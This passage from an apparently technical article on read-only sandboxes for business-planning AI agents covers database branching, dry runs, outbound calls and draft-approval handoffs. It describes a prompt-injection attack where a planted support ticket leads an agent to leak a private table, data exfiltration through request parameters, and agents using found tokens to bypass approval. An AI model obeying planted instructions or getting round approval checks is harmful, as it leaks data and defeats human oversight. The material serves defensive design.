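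Gou and colleagues cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds using 314 KB of new storage, whereas copying it in full took 115 seconds and 34 GB.

Some systems copy data below the database, in blocks of 4 to 64 KB, so changing one date may copy a whole block. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database this way on suitable file systems, but only while nothing is connected to the original. A shop would have to disconnect its order system every time the buyer asked a question.

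Other systems store a branch as a list of changes on top of its parent. If one branch starts from another, a read may have to search several lists, and reads slow down as the chain gets longer. Chronos avoids this by keeping all versions of a record in one table and labelling each with a range of numbers. Suppose the main data have the numbers 0 to 99. When a scenario starts, Chronos gives it 2 to 49 and reads the main data at 50. The record "delivery on day 10" is labelled 0 to 99, so it appears in both the scenario and the main data without being copied. When the scenario changes the date, Chronos splits the record into three versions: "day 10" for 0 and 1, "day 24" for 2 to 49, and "day 10" for 50 to 99. A read still needs only a single comparison to find the right version, however many branches there are.

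This method doesn't suit a strictly read-only sandbox if the main data are the live tables. The scenario has rewritten the label on a live record, so its account must have write permission. Live users still see day 10, which satisfies Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, but the stored state has changed, which violates the stricter equation. The separation also holds only if every query goes through Chronos, because a program that reads the table directly will find all three versions. In tests on PostgreSQL, Chronos reduced throughput by a factor of 1.18 to 1.75, and live work on the same tables would slow down too. A strict sandbox could run Chronos on a separate copy instead.

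The service that creates a branch may also be able to delete its parent, and PocketOS's agent showed the danger of an agent finding a token for such a service. A trusted program should therefore create the branch and give the agent a login that works only on that branch.

Some development teams use a copy filled with example data instead. The table compares it with the other three methods.

| Method | Isolation | Freshness | Cost of another scenario | Realism |
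|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay on live data | Depends on every read and write going through the overlay program; reads still load the live system | Can follow live data continuously | Grows with the number of changes | Real data, but the overlay may accept changes that the real database would reject |
| Database branch | The database or storage system separates the changes; the branch may share a machine with live work | Usually frozen when the branch starts | Small at first, then grows with changes; may need its own server | Real data, usually with the database's own rules |
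| Full copy | Strong, if the agent has no login to the original | Frozen when copying starts | Time and storage for all the data | Real data and the database's own rules |
| Copy with example data | Strong, with no real records to leak | Does not reflect current business | Usually small | Suitable for testing procedures, not for business answers |

The overlay can make a scenario less realistic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Chronos, which sits on top of existing databases, can't currently make them enforce their integrity constraints, such as "every order must name an existing supplier". A plan that works in the scenario might therefore break a rule that the live database enforces.

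None of the four methods is enough if it covers only the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang et al.) describes a web request that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. If the sandbox branches only the database, the request can still change live files and job queues. Chronos can put a database, a file system and a search index under one branch, which solves the problem for stored data.

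Programs that are already running are a separate difficulty. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs coding agents' tool calls in private overlays of the file system. An overlay can hold an edited program file, but a running server uses the old code until it restarts, so the system delays any test of that server until then. A business sandbox would have the same problem with a planning program that keeps yesterday's delivery dates in memory.

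### Palantir's Ontology scenarios

Palantir's software represents an organisation's data as an "Ontology" of objects (such as products and orders), the links between them and the actions that change them. Its Ontology scenarios, which are still in beta, combine an overlay with rules for updating it, deleting it and setting permissions.

A scenario consists of the edits made by one or more actions. If the buyer applies a "change delivery date" action in a scenario, the order shows day 24 there and day 10 in the main Ontology. Functions that she runs on the scenario read its version of the data and make their edits there too. The exception is functions built with AIP Logic, Palantir's tool for creating functions that use language models. Customers have to contact Palantir to run those on a scenario.

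Palantir's programming guide *Use scenarios with OSDK* describes how an agent can use a scenario through code. A program creates a "scenario client", an object that applies every read, total and action to the scenario. The program can also list the objects that the scenario has edited, which helps anyone reviewing its work. But the program creates the scenario client from an ordinary client, and actions sent through the ordinary client change live data. The code for the two looks almost the same. It would be safer for a separate program to create the scenario and give the agent only the scenario client.

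Scenario data and live data can also get mixed on screen. Palantir's *Temporary scenarios* describes a setting that makes a table load its data from the scenario instead of the main Ontology. If the person building the buyer's app forgets to turn it on for one table, the buyer may see the live value, day 10, in that table next to a plan for day 24.

The rules for actions can be looser inside a scenario than outside. An organisation might let any planner try an order of any size in a scenario but let only purchasing managers place real orders above 500 units. A planner can therefore use a scenario to create a plan they aren't allowed to apply, such as the order for 720 units. Applying the edits requires a separate merge action, and Palantir's *Merge scenarios* describes separate permissions for it.

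Palantir updates each scenario every 10 minutes by *rebasing* it, which means placing its edits on top of the latest main data. Users can't start a rebase themselves or change the interval. By default, Palantir deletes a scenario and its edits after 30 days to limit storage costs.

A team can also save a scenario as an object with an author and a description, share it and compare it with other scenarios. Palantir's *Store scenario metadata as objects* says this creates a durable audit trail of how people reached a decision. But the 30-day deletion also removes the saved object, so an organisation that wants to know a year later why it ordered 720 units should keep its own record.

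Scenarios can't contain other scenarios, so an agent testing two variants of a half-finished plan has to build two scenarios and repeat the shared steps in each. A scenario also can't show the Ontology as it was at some past moment, which matters when the live data change during a comparison.

### When the base state moves

A scenario that overlays its changes on a base state that is still being updated mixes new data with older changes. Workday's *Concept*, a help page for its planning software, gives the example of a budget with expenses of 10,000 for January, 12,000 for February and 8,000 for March. A planner's scenario lowers January to 8,000 and February to 10,000. Somebody then changes the base budget to 9,000 for January and 10,000 for March. The scenario takes the new March figure but keeps its own January figure of 8,000.

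That follows the overlay rules, but it may not be what the planner meant. Her 8,000 was a cut of 2,000 when she entered it and is now a cut of 1,000, because the overlay stores the figure she entered and not the reasoning behind it. The buyer's trial order can go wrong in the same way. It was for 720 units because the stock was 1,200. If a rebase brings in a lower stock figure, the order stays at 720 unless something recalculates it.

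Comparisons are even more vulnerable. Suppose the buyer is choosing between waiting for the late delivery on day 24 (scenario A) and switching to a second supplier who can deliver on day 22 (scenario B). While she is comparing them, a recount finds that 240 of her 1,200 units are damaged. That leaves 960 units, so her stock will last 12 days instead of 15.

| Stock that the scenario reads | Shortfall in A, delivery on day 24 | Shortfall in B, delivery on day 22 |
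|---|---|---|
| 1,200, before the recount | 9 days, 720 units | 7 days, 560 units |
| 960, after the recount | 12 days, 960 units | 10 days, 800 units |

B is better by 160 units with either stock figure. But if the agent calculates A before the recount and B after a rebase brings in the new figure, the buyer compares 720 for A with 800 for B and wrongly chooses A. Each result was correct when the agent calculated it. In Palantir's design this could happen whenever a rebase falls between the two calculations, and the buyer can't postpone the rebase. Ordinary sales would hardly matter, since she sells about half a unit in 10 minutes, but a recount or a cancelled order can change the figures a lot at once.

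A frozen snapshot avoids the problem by giving both scenarios the old figure of 1,200. The buyer compares 720 with 560 and correctly chooses B, but she would then draft an emergency order for 560 units when she needs 800. It makes sense to compare options on the same frozen base state, then recalculate on current data before drafting anything. If the change in data could affect the ranking, she should recalculate every option, not just the winner.

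*Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small database, designed to run in a web browser, that lets the user decide when a branch picks up changes to the main data. A branch shows the main data as they stood when it started, plus its own changes. A rebase command moves that starting point forward to the present. If somebody has rebased or deleted a branch since a program last used it, the program's next statement produces an error instead of silently reading out-of-date data. The same behaviour would help an agent halfway through a comparison.

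A sandbox could also track what each answer depends on. Yu and colleagues record the version of every file that a tool call reads, and their system discards the result if any of those files has changed by the time the agent needs it. In 4,010 audited checks, the system never accepted a result that it should have discarded. A business sandbox could track the versions of records in the same way, and mark the answer for scenario A as out of date as soon as the recount changed the stock figure.

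Some kinds of overlay need a base state that doesn't change. Chronos can branch a folder of files without copying them. It stores only the 4 KB blocks that a scenario changes and reads the rest from the original folder. Zhou and colleagues require that folder to stay unchanged while any sandbox uses it. Otherwise a scenario could read a file that mixes its own edited block with blocks from a later version, a combination that nobody ever wrote. An overlay of whole records is less fragile, but it can still pair an old order with a new price.

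### How many scenarios agents create

Designers of scenario software for people can assume that each person will make only a few scenarios. Workday allows 15 per user. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 2,923 GitHub projects, only 91 of which had created more than 30 branches.

Agents seem to need many more branches than humans do. Liu and colleagues report that agents at Neon, the company that hosts Replit's production databases, created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, which undo changes. If both ratios cover the same users, agents rolled back two and a half times as often per branch. The paper gives these figures in one sentence, without dates, numbers of users or a method, so they are only a rough indication. They suggest that discarding a scenario has to take as few computing resources as starting one.

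BranchBench tests whether databases can meet this kind of demand. Agents in the benchmark repeat a cycle in which they create a branch, change it, run queries to judge the result and perhaps delete it. Ang and colleagues use this cycle to build five workloads:

- In software development, agents change the structure of tables, fill in new columns and run tests.
- In failure reproduction, an agent replays parts of a transaction log to find the transaction that caused an error.
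- In data cleaning, agents try different repairs and compare the results.
- In Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that keeps extending the most promising partial plans, agents take 1,000 steps and build branches up to 25 levels deep.
- In simulation, 1,000 branches each play out a different possible future.

The last is closest to the buyer's problem. She doesn't know whether the delivery will come on day 24, so she could learn more from 1,000 scenarios with different delays and sales than from one.

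The researchers tested six systems on five workloads, using data for a wholesale business with five warehouses. Each workload had a two-hour limit, and no system completed all five workloads.

| System | How it creates branches | Workloads completed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolt | A tree of data chunks, with all branches in one process | Software development, failure reproduction, data cleaning | Reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated |
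| Neon | A shared log of changes, with a separate server for each branch | Failure reproduction | The service allowed only 20 active branches |
| TigerData | Shared storage blocks | Failure reproduction | Slow branch creation and undocumented limits on requests |
| Xata | Shared storage blocks | None | The company disabled the researchers' access |
| PostgreSQL file copy | Shared disk blocks | Failure reproduction, simulation | Cannot clone a database with open connections |
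| PostgreSQL transactions | Changes that the database can undo | Failure reproduction, simulation | Cannot move between branches without undoing work |

Several of these obstacles come from commercial services rather than the branching method, so Xata's result, for example, is weak evidence about its design. Neon completed 348 of the 1,000 simulation steps and 33 of the 1,000 tree-search steps. Dolt completed 170 tree-search steps.

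Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because it starts a server for each branch and partly because the researchers reached it over a network. Once a branch was running, Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's, especially when a query covered a range of records. Dolt read single records faster because it ran on the researchers' own machine. Dolt would therefore be better for an agent that checks one delivery date in each of many scenarios, and Neon for one that scans the whole order book in a few scenarios.

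Ang and colleagues found two other limits that matter for a sandbox. None of the systems could run one query across many branches, so an agent calculating the average shortfall over 1,000 scenarios has to collect the results itself. Deleting a branch also doesn't always delete its data. Dolt kept the full history of deleted branches, while Neon reclaimed the space.

Newer systems have passed some of these limits. Zhou and colleagues report that Chronos and PostgreSQL cloning on the Btrfs file system both completed all five workloads, but Chronos ran the tree search 16.7 times as fast. When Gou and colleagues ran the simulation with 1,000 agents on about 47 million rows, Git4Data finished in 400 seconds. Creating branches was no longer the bottleneck, and most of the remaining overhead came from agents competing for the same processors and disks.

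BranchBench deliberately covers one task at a time, with all branches growing from a single starting state and no other person or agent using the database. This makes the systems easier to compare, but in a sandbox's normal conditions customers keep buying, several planners run agents at once and scenarios may slow down live work. BranchBench also measures only time and storage, so it doesn't show whether a change in one branch ever appears in another or in the parent. Zhou and colleagues tested heavier concurrent use, with up to 128 agents working on private branches and merging their results into a shared one. No half-finished merge became visible, but they did not check whether changes escaped from a private branch before its agent merged it.

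## Calls to email, payment and other outside services

The sandbox can discard a trial order that a scenario places in an overlay, because the order is only a record in storage that the sandbox controls. It can't take back an email to the supplier, because the message is on somebody else's mail server. A card payment can be refunded, but the refund is a second real payment. A locked database session or a private branch doesn't prevent the email or the payment, because the agent's tools call the outside service directly.

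Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *AOSPEC* while trying to make agents faster. Their system predicts an agent's next tool call and runs it early in an isolated copy of the environment. If the agent then makes exactly that call from the same starting state, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it discards the copy. The system doesn't run a call early if the copy can't contain its effects, because it couldn't discard them after a wrong prediction. Likewise, a sandbox must not make a call whose effects it can't discard, and has to give the agent a substitute for the answer.

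### Which calls change the receiver

Suppose the buyer's agent is looking for a wholesaler that can supply the 720 units. Reading a published price list changes nothing that matters to the wholesaler. Reserving stock for 24 hours does affect the wholesaler, even though the reservation lapses by itself, because other customers can't buy those units in the meantime. A request for a quotation is harder to classify, because a program might answer it, or a salesperson might spend an afternoon on it and set goods aside.

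HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a convention for identifying read-only requests. Each request names a method, such as GET to fetch something, POST to submit something or DELETE to remove it. Under the current standard, RFC 9110 (reproduced in Varnish's *rfc9110*), a method is "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. GET and three less familiar methods are safe, but POST and DELETE are not.

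The definition of a safe request covers only what the sender asks for. The standard allows a server to cause side effects in response, though the sender can't be held accountable for them. One of its examples is a click on an advertisement, which is a safe request but often charges the advertiser. A sandbox, however, is supposed to ensure that nothing changes, regardless of who is accountable.

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. The software company 37signals soon heard from customers whose pages were disappearing from its new organiser, Backpack. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, explains that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including those labelled "delete this". Backpack's "Are you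 sure?" prompts didn't help because they ran in the browser when a person clicked, so the accelerator bypassed them.

Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, said the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark, on the assumption that a link that performed an action would normally have one. Like the word filters on SQL queries, this rule classified requests by their text. Hicks also describes a user who couldn't stay logged in to his webmail, apparently because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

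37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause, and its president, Jason Fried, conceded that deletions should have used buttons instead of links. But the standard at the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) pointed out that a companion document defines that phrase to allow exceptions. Many developers had assumed that pages behind a login were an exception because search engines couldn't reach them, but the accelerator could reach those pages because it ran in the user's own browser. *Google: Recall, Developers: Improve*, by the 37signals programmer DHH, says that Backpack switched to POST on 6 May, the day after the company had traced the problem.

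RFC 9110 is firmer. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the site's owner must disable that action for safe methods. Nobody can make every owner comply, though, and an agent that browses with an employee's login is in the accelerator's position. A GET can set off a deletion just as a SELECT can call a database function that writes. It might even do so twice, because, as IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP* warns, software can and does retry GET requests that fail. (The IETF is the body that publishes the web's technical standards.)

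Sorting calls by HTTP method can also block calls that only read data. Long or complicated searches don't fit well into a web address, so many services accept them by POST, and a sandbox that blocks every POST loses those searches. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, June 2026) defines a safe method that can carry a long query in the body of the request. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) describes it as the first new standard method since 2010. QUERY will help where services adopt it, but its safety is also a convention that a service can break. A sandbox is safer if it allows only specific calls that somebody has checked and uses a login that the outside service restricts to reading.

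### Substitutes for the real answer

The agent needs a substitute for every other call, and the substitute's errors carry into the scenario's result. Suppose the agent tries to order the 720 units through a wholesaler's ordering service. The wholesaler has only 500, so a real order would leave the buyer 220 units short. The table shows what might happen with a substitute.

| Substitute | What the agent might receive | Remaining shortfall in the scenario |
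|---|---|---|
| Blocked call | "Not sent" | 720 units, or no figure |
| Recorded answer | "300 units confirmed", from an order last month | 420 units |
| Hand-written stand-in | "720 units confirmed", because it accepts every order | None |
| Answer from a language model | "650 units confirmed", a plausible invention | 70 units |
| The wholesaler's own dry run | "500 units available" | 220 units |

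Blocking is the least misleading of these approaches, but the scenario can't continue past the blocked call. If the agent receives an ordinary network error, it may keep retrying, or conclude that the wholesaler is out of business and drop a good option from the comparison. The sandbox should therefore return a message that can't be mistaken for a failure, and list the call in the result as an unanswered question.

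A sandbox can replay recorded answers, which were at least true when they were recorded. Programmers often test software this way, saving the real replies to a set of requests and playing them back. But in a scenario the agent makes new requests. If the replay program requires an exact match, an order for 720 units that was never recorded gets no answer, as if the call had been blocked. If it accepts a near match, the agent gets the answer to a different order. Chen and colleagues tested a method that reuses earlier tool results to save time. It worked well where results recurred, but with several combinations of agent software and model, the slow calls rarely returned the same output again, and the method saved little time. Calls that look up prices and stock levels are also likely to return different results over time.

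A hand-written *stand-in* is a program that answers like the real service but performs no real action. It can handle new questions, but its answers reflect only what its author put into it. Authors often write stand-ins to keep a software test running, so they may take the shortcut of accepting every order, which makes scenarios too optimistic. The real service may also change its rules without anyone updating the stand-in.

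A stand-in service used in scenarios must also keep a record of what the agent has done. If the agent places an order and then asks for its status, a reply of "no such order" would derail the scenario. Fruxon's *Sandbox Workspace* documents a commercial version that is part of a platform for building agents. It stores what the agent writes, shows which records a run added, changed or removed, and can restore the earlier state. But everyone who tests against the same connection shares one store, so scenarios can interfere with each other even if none of them touches a live system. For example, if one planner's agent buys the wholesaler's 500 simulated units, the next planner's agent may find none left.

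Some outside services offer their own test environments. These use the vendor's real message formats, and probably much of its real code, but the stock and customers are usually invented. Fruxon can route calls to such an environment but can't show what changed inside it.

A language model can write an answer to any request, which makes it the most flexible substitute and the hardest to check. Chen and colleagues measured how well a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicts what a tool will return. On one set of command-line tasks, its best guess was right 2.4% of the time, and 29.1% after training on records of similar work. With five guesses, the trained model reached 32.9% and the untrained one 28.1%. They counted only exact matches, though a scenario could still work with a confirmation in different words. A larger model would presumably do better too. But some answers depend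 on facts that aren't in any text the model has been given, such as the files on a particular machine or, here, the 500 units in the wholesaler's warehouse, and training on past orders can't supply those facts.

That system works despite poor guesses because it also waits for the real answer and discards any work based on a wrong guess. A sandbox never receives the real answer, so a guessed reply such as "650 units confirmed" stays in the scenario and looks like a fact.

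Fruxon uses a model more cautiously, to fill the stand-in with records before a run. A user describes the data, and the model produces up to 100 records at a time, which people can inspect and edit. Later answers at least come from the same records. According to the documentation, vague descriptions produce generic data.

For some calls, the sandbox should treat the answer as part of the scenario. If the agent emails the supplier to ask for an earlier delivery, a stand-in can report that the message was sent, but the result depends on what a person at the supplier would reply. The buyer can assume a reply and vary it, just as she assumed the delivery on day 24. With the wholesaler, she could try confirmations of 300, 500 and 720 units and see shortfalls of 420, 220 and none. She learns more from this range than from one invented figure, and she can see which figure to check by telephone.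 The sandbox should always mark results that depend on a substitute.

### Dry runs

A *dry run* is a mode in which the real service checks a request and reports the result without carrying it out. It can be the most accurate substitute, because the service applies its own rules to its current data. Services vary widely in how much they check, and the sandbox relies on the service to stop before carrying out the request.

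Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has one of the more thorough dry runs. Its users send descriptions of what should run to a central server. At first they could do a dry run only on their own computer. That missed any check that only the server performs, as Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains, and couldn't show how the server would alter the request. A server-side dry run puts the request through every normal stage except the last, in which the server would store the object. The server fills in missing values, merges the request with what already exists, checks the result and returns the finished object.

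Skipping the storage stage isn't always enough, because organisations can extend Kubernetes with hooks, which are outside programs that the server calls to check or change a request while processing it. A hook could also do other things, such as update a record in another system. The server can't undo those actions, even if it doesn't store the object.

Each hook must therefore declare either that it never has side effects or that it suppresses them during dry runs. Without such a declaration, the server does not call the hook and the whole dry run fails, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. In a forum thread, *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of Elastic's search software ran into this failure because the configuration listed the side effects of Elastic's hooks as "Unknown". This is inconvenient, but a sandbox should refuse a call when its side effects are unknown.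 The server doesn't test the declaration, however, so it relies on the hook's author to be accurate.

The built-in parts of Kubernetes needed the same attention. The design document, *KEP-576* (2018), gives quotas as an example. The component that enforces them adjusts the remaining allowance as it processes a request, before anyone knows whether the request will succeed. If dry runs did this too, an agent trying out a hundred configurations could use up a team's allowance without creating anything.

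Even a faithful dry run checks each request against the live state without saving the result. If an agent does a dry run that creates an object and then another that updates it, the second returns "not found". Dry runs therefore suit the first outside action in a scenario better than a chain of actions. Kubernetes also warns users not to rely on values that the server generates, such as names, identifiers and some network addresses, because the real request will probably produce different ones. An address that an agent copies from a dry run into a draft may never exist.

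A bigger problem is that a Kubernetes dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so an agent that can do a dry run can also make real changes by leaving out a setting. It might do this by accident, because the request has to contain "dryRun=All". According to the design document, "dryRun" with no value keeps the normal behaviour, so the request makes real changes. The sandbox should never give the agent the login, but should give it to a separate program that adds "dryRun=All" to every request.

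In Amazon's cloud services (AWS), *dryRun* is a narrower check that tests only whether the caller has permission for an operation. If the caller does, the service returns an error called DryRunOperation, and if not, an error called UnauthorizedOperation. An agent that treats every error as a failure will therefore misread a passed check. Passing also doesn't mean the operation will succeed, because a caller may have permission to start a server when none is available. In the wholesaler example, this kind of dry run would confirm that the buyer has an account but reveal nothing about the 500 units.

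In a dry run, AWS's service for managing encryption keys checks the parameters of the call as well. AWS bills each dry run as a normal request and counts it against the same request limit. A busy agent could therefore use up the limit and cause the service to refuse live requests, so the sandbox would affect the live service even though it changed no keys. Amazon is still adding the dry-run option to its services. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) describes its addition to a data-streaming service in September 2026.

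Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from written configuration files, has a separate plan step. It reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the files and lists what it would create, change or destroy. A later command carries out the changes. The cloud provider hasn't approved these changes at the plan stage, so the real run can still fail if a name is taken or the account has reached a limit. The plan also can't show values that the provider will only assign later. If the configuration uses outside programs to look up data, Terraform can run them during planning, so planning itself can have side effects.

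### How a read can carry data out

Even a call that changes nothing at the receiver can leak information to it. To fetch a weather forecast, the agent sends an address that might end in "place=Hull", but nothing stops it from adding "&stock=1200". The weather service may ignore the extra text or return an error, but by then it has received the stock figure and probably logged it. InfoQ lists such leaks into logs among the drawbacks of GET. Moving the text into the body of a QUERY or POST keeps it out of many logs, but the receiver still gets it.

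An agent might include private data by mistake. It might also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in text it reads, which is known as *prompt injection*. A team at General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with the MCP server for Supabase, as Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks an agent to list the latest tickets. The agent follows the planted instructions, fetches the contents of a private table and adds them to the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The agent can reach the table because its account bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows.

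Willison calls the combination behind this attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may contain malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The attack sent data out by writing to the database, which Supabase's read-only mode would have blocked. The other two elements remain in read-only mode, and Willison still considers the risk "enormous". The agent could send data out through any other tool that can contact outside systems, such as an email function, a tool for fetching web pages, or a chat window that loads an image from an address the agent has written.

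Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) largely agrees, and names prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode. Supabase wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands inside them, and experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without removing it. The company also notes that nobody had reported a real leak from a customer through its MCP server, so the evidence is of a working attack, not actual losses.

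Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. That advice doesn't suit a read-only sandbox, which is meant to answer questions about the firm as it is today. The agent has access to private data by design, and it also reads untrusted text, because live records contain order notes, customer messages and emails from suppliers. The only risk factor the designer can remove is the agent's ability to send data out.

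### Closed by default

The sandbox should therefore start with no outbound access. The network has to enforce this, since telling the model not to make outside calls has the same weakness as telling it not to write. The agent's machine can reach only a *gateway*, a separate program that makes approved calls on its behalf. Somebody must confirm that the block works, because evaluators have sometimes left test environments online by mistake.

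Blocking all outside calls is easy if the scenario needs only the firm's own records, but the buyer's question may also need outside data. A storm could keep the ship from arriving on day 24, and the cost of the emergency order depends on today's price.

A sandbox can let the agent read from the live service and send only its writes to the stand-in, as Fruxon's "read-through" mode does. The agent gets real answers, but any read request could also carry data out of the sandbox. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites only partly addresses this. If the agent can write free text into a request, it can still send any data to an approved site, and some sites let strangers read what others have sent.

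A better arrangement is for the gateway to download the same data on a fixed schedule, whether or not any scenario needs them, and add them to the base state. If each hour it fetches the forecast for every port and the wholesaler's whole price list, its requests don't depend on anything in the sandbox and so can't reveal anything about it.

Where that is impractical, the gateway can follow Lampson's remedy of narrowing a channel that can't be closed. It can offer fixed requests in which the agent only picks from a list, which keeps the leak small enough to calculate. A choice among 64 ports conveys at most 6 bits. A thousand such requests could carry 6,000 bits, or 750 characters of text, enough for a few passwords. With a limit of 20 requests, the choices can carry 15 characters. The timing of the requests adds a little more, unless the gateway sends them at regular intervals.

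Both arrangements make the results less accurate. Suppose the gateway downloads forecasts every six hours, and just after one download a new forecast moves the ship's arrival from day 24 to day 26. Until the next download, every scenario understates the shortfall by two days' sales, or 160 units. The price list can also be out of date, and some wholesalers quote only for a particular quantity on a particular day, so they have no list to download. Somebody also has to foresee which outside data will matter. If the agent finds that the delay depends on a strike at a port whose data nobody arranged to download, it can only report that it needs the information, and the buyer has to look it up.

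## Turning a scenario's result into a draft

When the buyer has her answer, the overlay holds a delivery on day 24, a trial order for 720 units and a new value for the order counter. The trial order is the only one the firm might want to carry out. The delivery date is an assumption, and the counter value is bookkeeping. If a program copied all three to the live system, the warehouse would expect the delivery on the wrong day.

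The handoff to the live system therefore has five steps:

1. The agent finishes, and the sandbox stops accepting changes to the scenario.
2. A trusted program extracts the proposed actions and leaves the assumptions behind.
3. The program stores the actions as a draft, with the information a reviewer needs.
4. A person, or a process with its own authority, examines the draft and approves or rejects it.
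5. A commit program, using a login that the agent can't use, applies the approved draft.

Extraction is easiest if the agent has one tool for setting assumptions and another for proposing actions, because the program can then separate the two by which tool made each change.

### What the draft contains

If today is day 0 and the wholesaler charges £4 a unit, the draft might look like this:

| Item | In this draft | Failure it prevents |
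|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Order 720 units from the wholesaler at £4 each, £2,880 in total, for delivery by the close of day 15 | The manager approves a summary and the system does something else |
| Base state | 1,200 units in stock, 80 sold a day, delivery due on day 10, all read at the close of day 0 | Nobody can tell whether the figures behind the order still hold |
| Assumptions | The delivery comes on day 24, sales stay at 80 a day, and the wholesaler has 720 units (a stand-in's answer, unconfirmed) | The manager mistakes a guess for a fact |
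| Expected effect | No days without stock instead of 9; 720 surplus units if the delivery comes on day 10 after all | The manager can't weigh the cost of being wrong |
| Expiry | Close of day 2, when the quoted price lapses | Somebody finds the draft on day 25, after the late delivery, and orders 720 units that the firm doesn't need |
| Permitted approver | A purchasing manager who did not request the scenario | A warehouse clerk commits the order |
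| Unique key | D-0381 | A double click orders 1,440 units |

The draft has to specify the complete action. If it contained only "cover the shortfall", the commit program would have to choose an order, which might not be the one the manager had in mind. An email draft needs its full text and every recipient, including blind copies.

The agent can propose the action and list its assumptions, but a trusted program should record which data the agent read, set the expiry, assign the key and look up the approver in the firm's rules. Otherwise, an agent that followed a planted instruction could name the clerk as approver and make the draft valid for a year.

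### Separate identities

A draft offers no protection if the agent can skip it. If the agent's login can place orders, only its instructions discourage it from placing one without storing a draft. The sandbox's credentials should therefore let the agent add a draft but not approve it, commit it or change it after review.

The ban on changing a draft after approval is easy to forget. Suppose the manager approves an order for 720 units and the agent then edits the draft to 7,200. If the approval refers only to "draft D-0381", the commit program will order 7,200. The approval should refer to the draft's content. For example, the system can calculate a fingerprint of the draft (a short code that changes if the text does) when the manager approves it, and the commit program can refuse a draft whose fingerprint differs.

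GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, applies similar rules to its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent's draft is a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. According to GitHub, the agent can add changes to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own pull request. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either. Otherwise, she could get around a rule requiring a second person's approval by having the agent write her changes. When the agent runs on a schedule, whoever set up the schedule can't approve the pull request. GitHub also links each of the agent's changes to a log of the session that produced it, and a similar link would be useful in the buyer's draft.

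The examiner can be a program. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let an AI reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and an approval lapses if anyone adds changes afterwards. A firm could similarly let a program approve orders below £500. That program needs its own login, and the agent must not be able to change the program's rules. A separate login doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since two models may make the same mistake.

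### Permission to draft and permission to send

Whether a sandbox can separate these identities depends partly on the permissions that outside services offer. Suppose the agent writes an email asking the supplier to confirm the delivery date. Ideally, the sandbox would have a login that can save the email as a draft but can't send it.

A sandbox needs permission to draft emails without being able to send them, which Gmail doesn't offer. Google describes its drafting permission, gmail.compose, as "Manage drafts and send emails". The command that sends a stored draft also accepts this permission, according to *Method*, Google's reference page for that command. Gmail does offer the reverse, a permission to send without drafting.

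In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Outlook mail, a program needs the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft and a separate permission, Mail.Send, to send it.

| Permission | Create a draft | Send a stored draft | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.compose | Yes | Yes | Sending new emails |
| Gmail: gmail.send | No | No | Sending new emails |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | No | Reading, changing and deleting mail |
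| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | Yes | Sending new emails |

Microsoft's drafting permission is still much broader than drafting requires. Its variant for shared mailboxes lets a program create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it, according to *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*. An agent with this kind of permission could delete the supplier's emails. From 31 December 2026, Microsoft will require a higher permission to change the subject, text or recipients of emails that aren't drafts (*Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API*, 2026). Mail.ReadWrite will still be enough to edit drafts, so an agent could alter the email to the supplier after the manager has read it and before she sends it.

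Google's MCP server for Gmail has the opposite problem. Google lists nine tools, including one that creates drafts but none that sends them. But the setup instructions call for the gmail.compose permission, which also allows sending email. If the agent can run code and get hold of the access token, it can bypass the server and call Gmail directly, much as PocketOS's agent called Railway.

A restriction that exists only because a product lacks a feature can also disappear when the product changes. In December 2025, Claude's Gmail integration could not create or modify emails, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. By August 2026 it could send them, as Schoon reports in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Claude asks the user first by default, but Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes an Auto mode in which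 Claude can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags it, and warns that the check can miss risky actions. A firm that had relied on Claude being unable to send emails would now depend on a setting to prevent it from sending them without approval.

If a service has no draft-only permission, the sandbox should store its drafts somewhere else. For an email, the agent can put the text in a queue that the firm controls. Once the manager approves it, a commit program creates and sends the email using a Gmail login that the agent can never access.

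### Palantir's merge action and some alternatives

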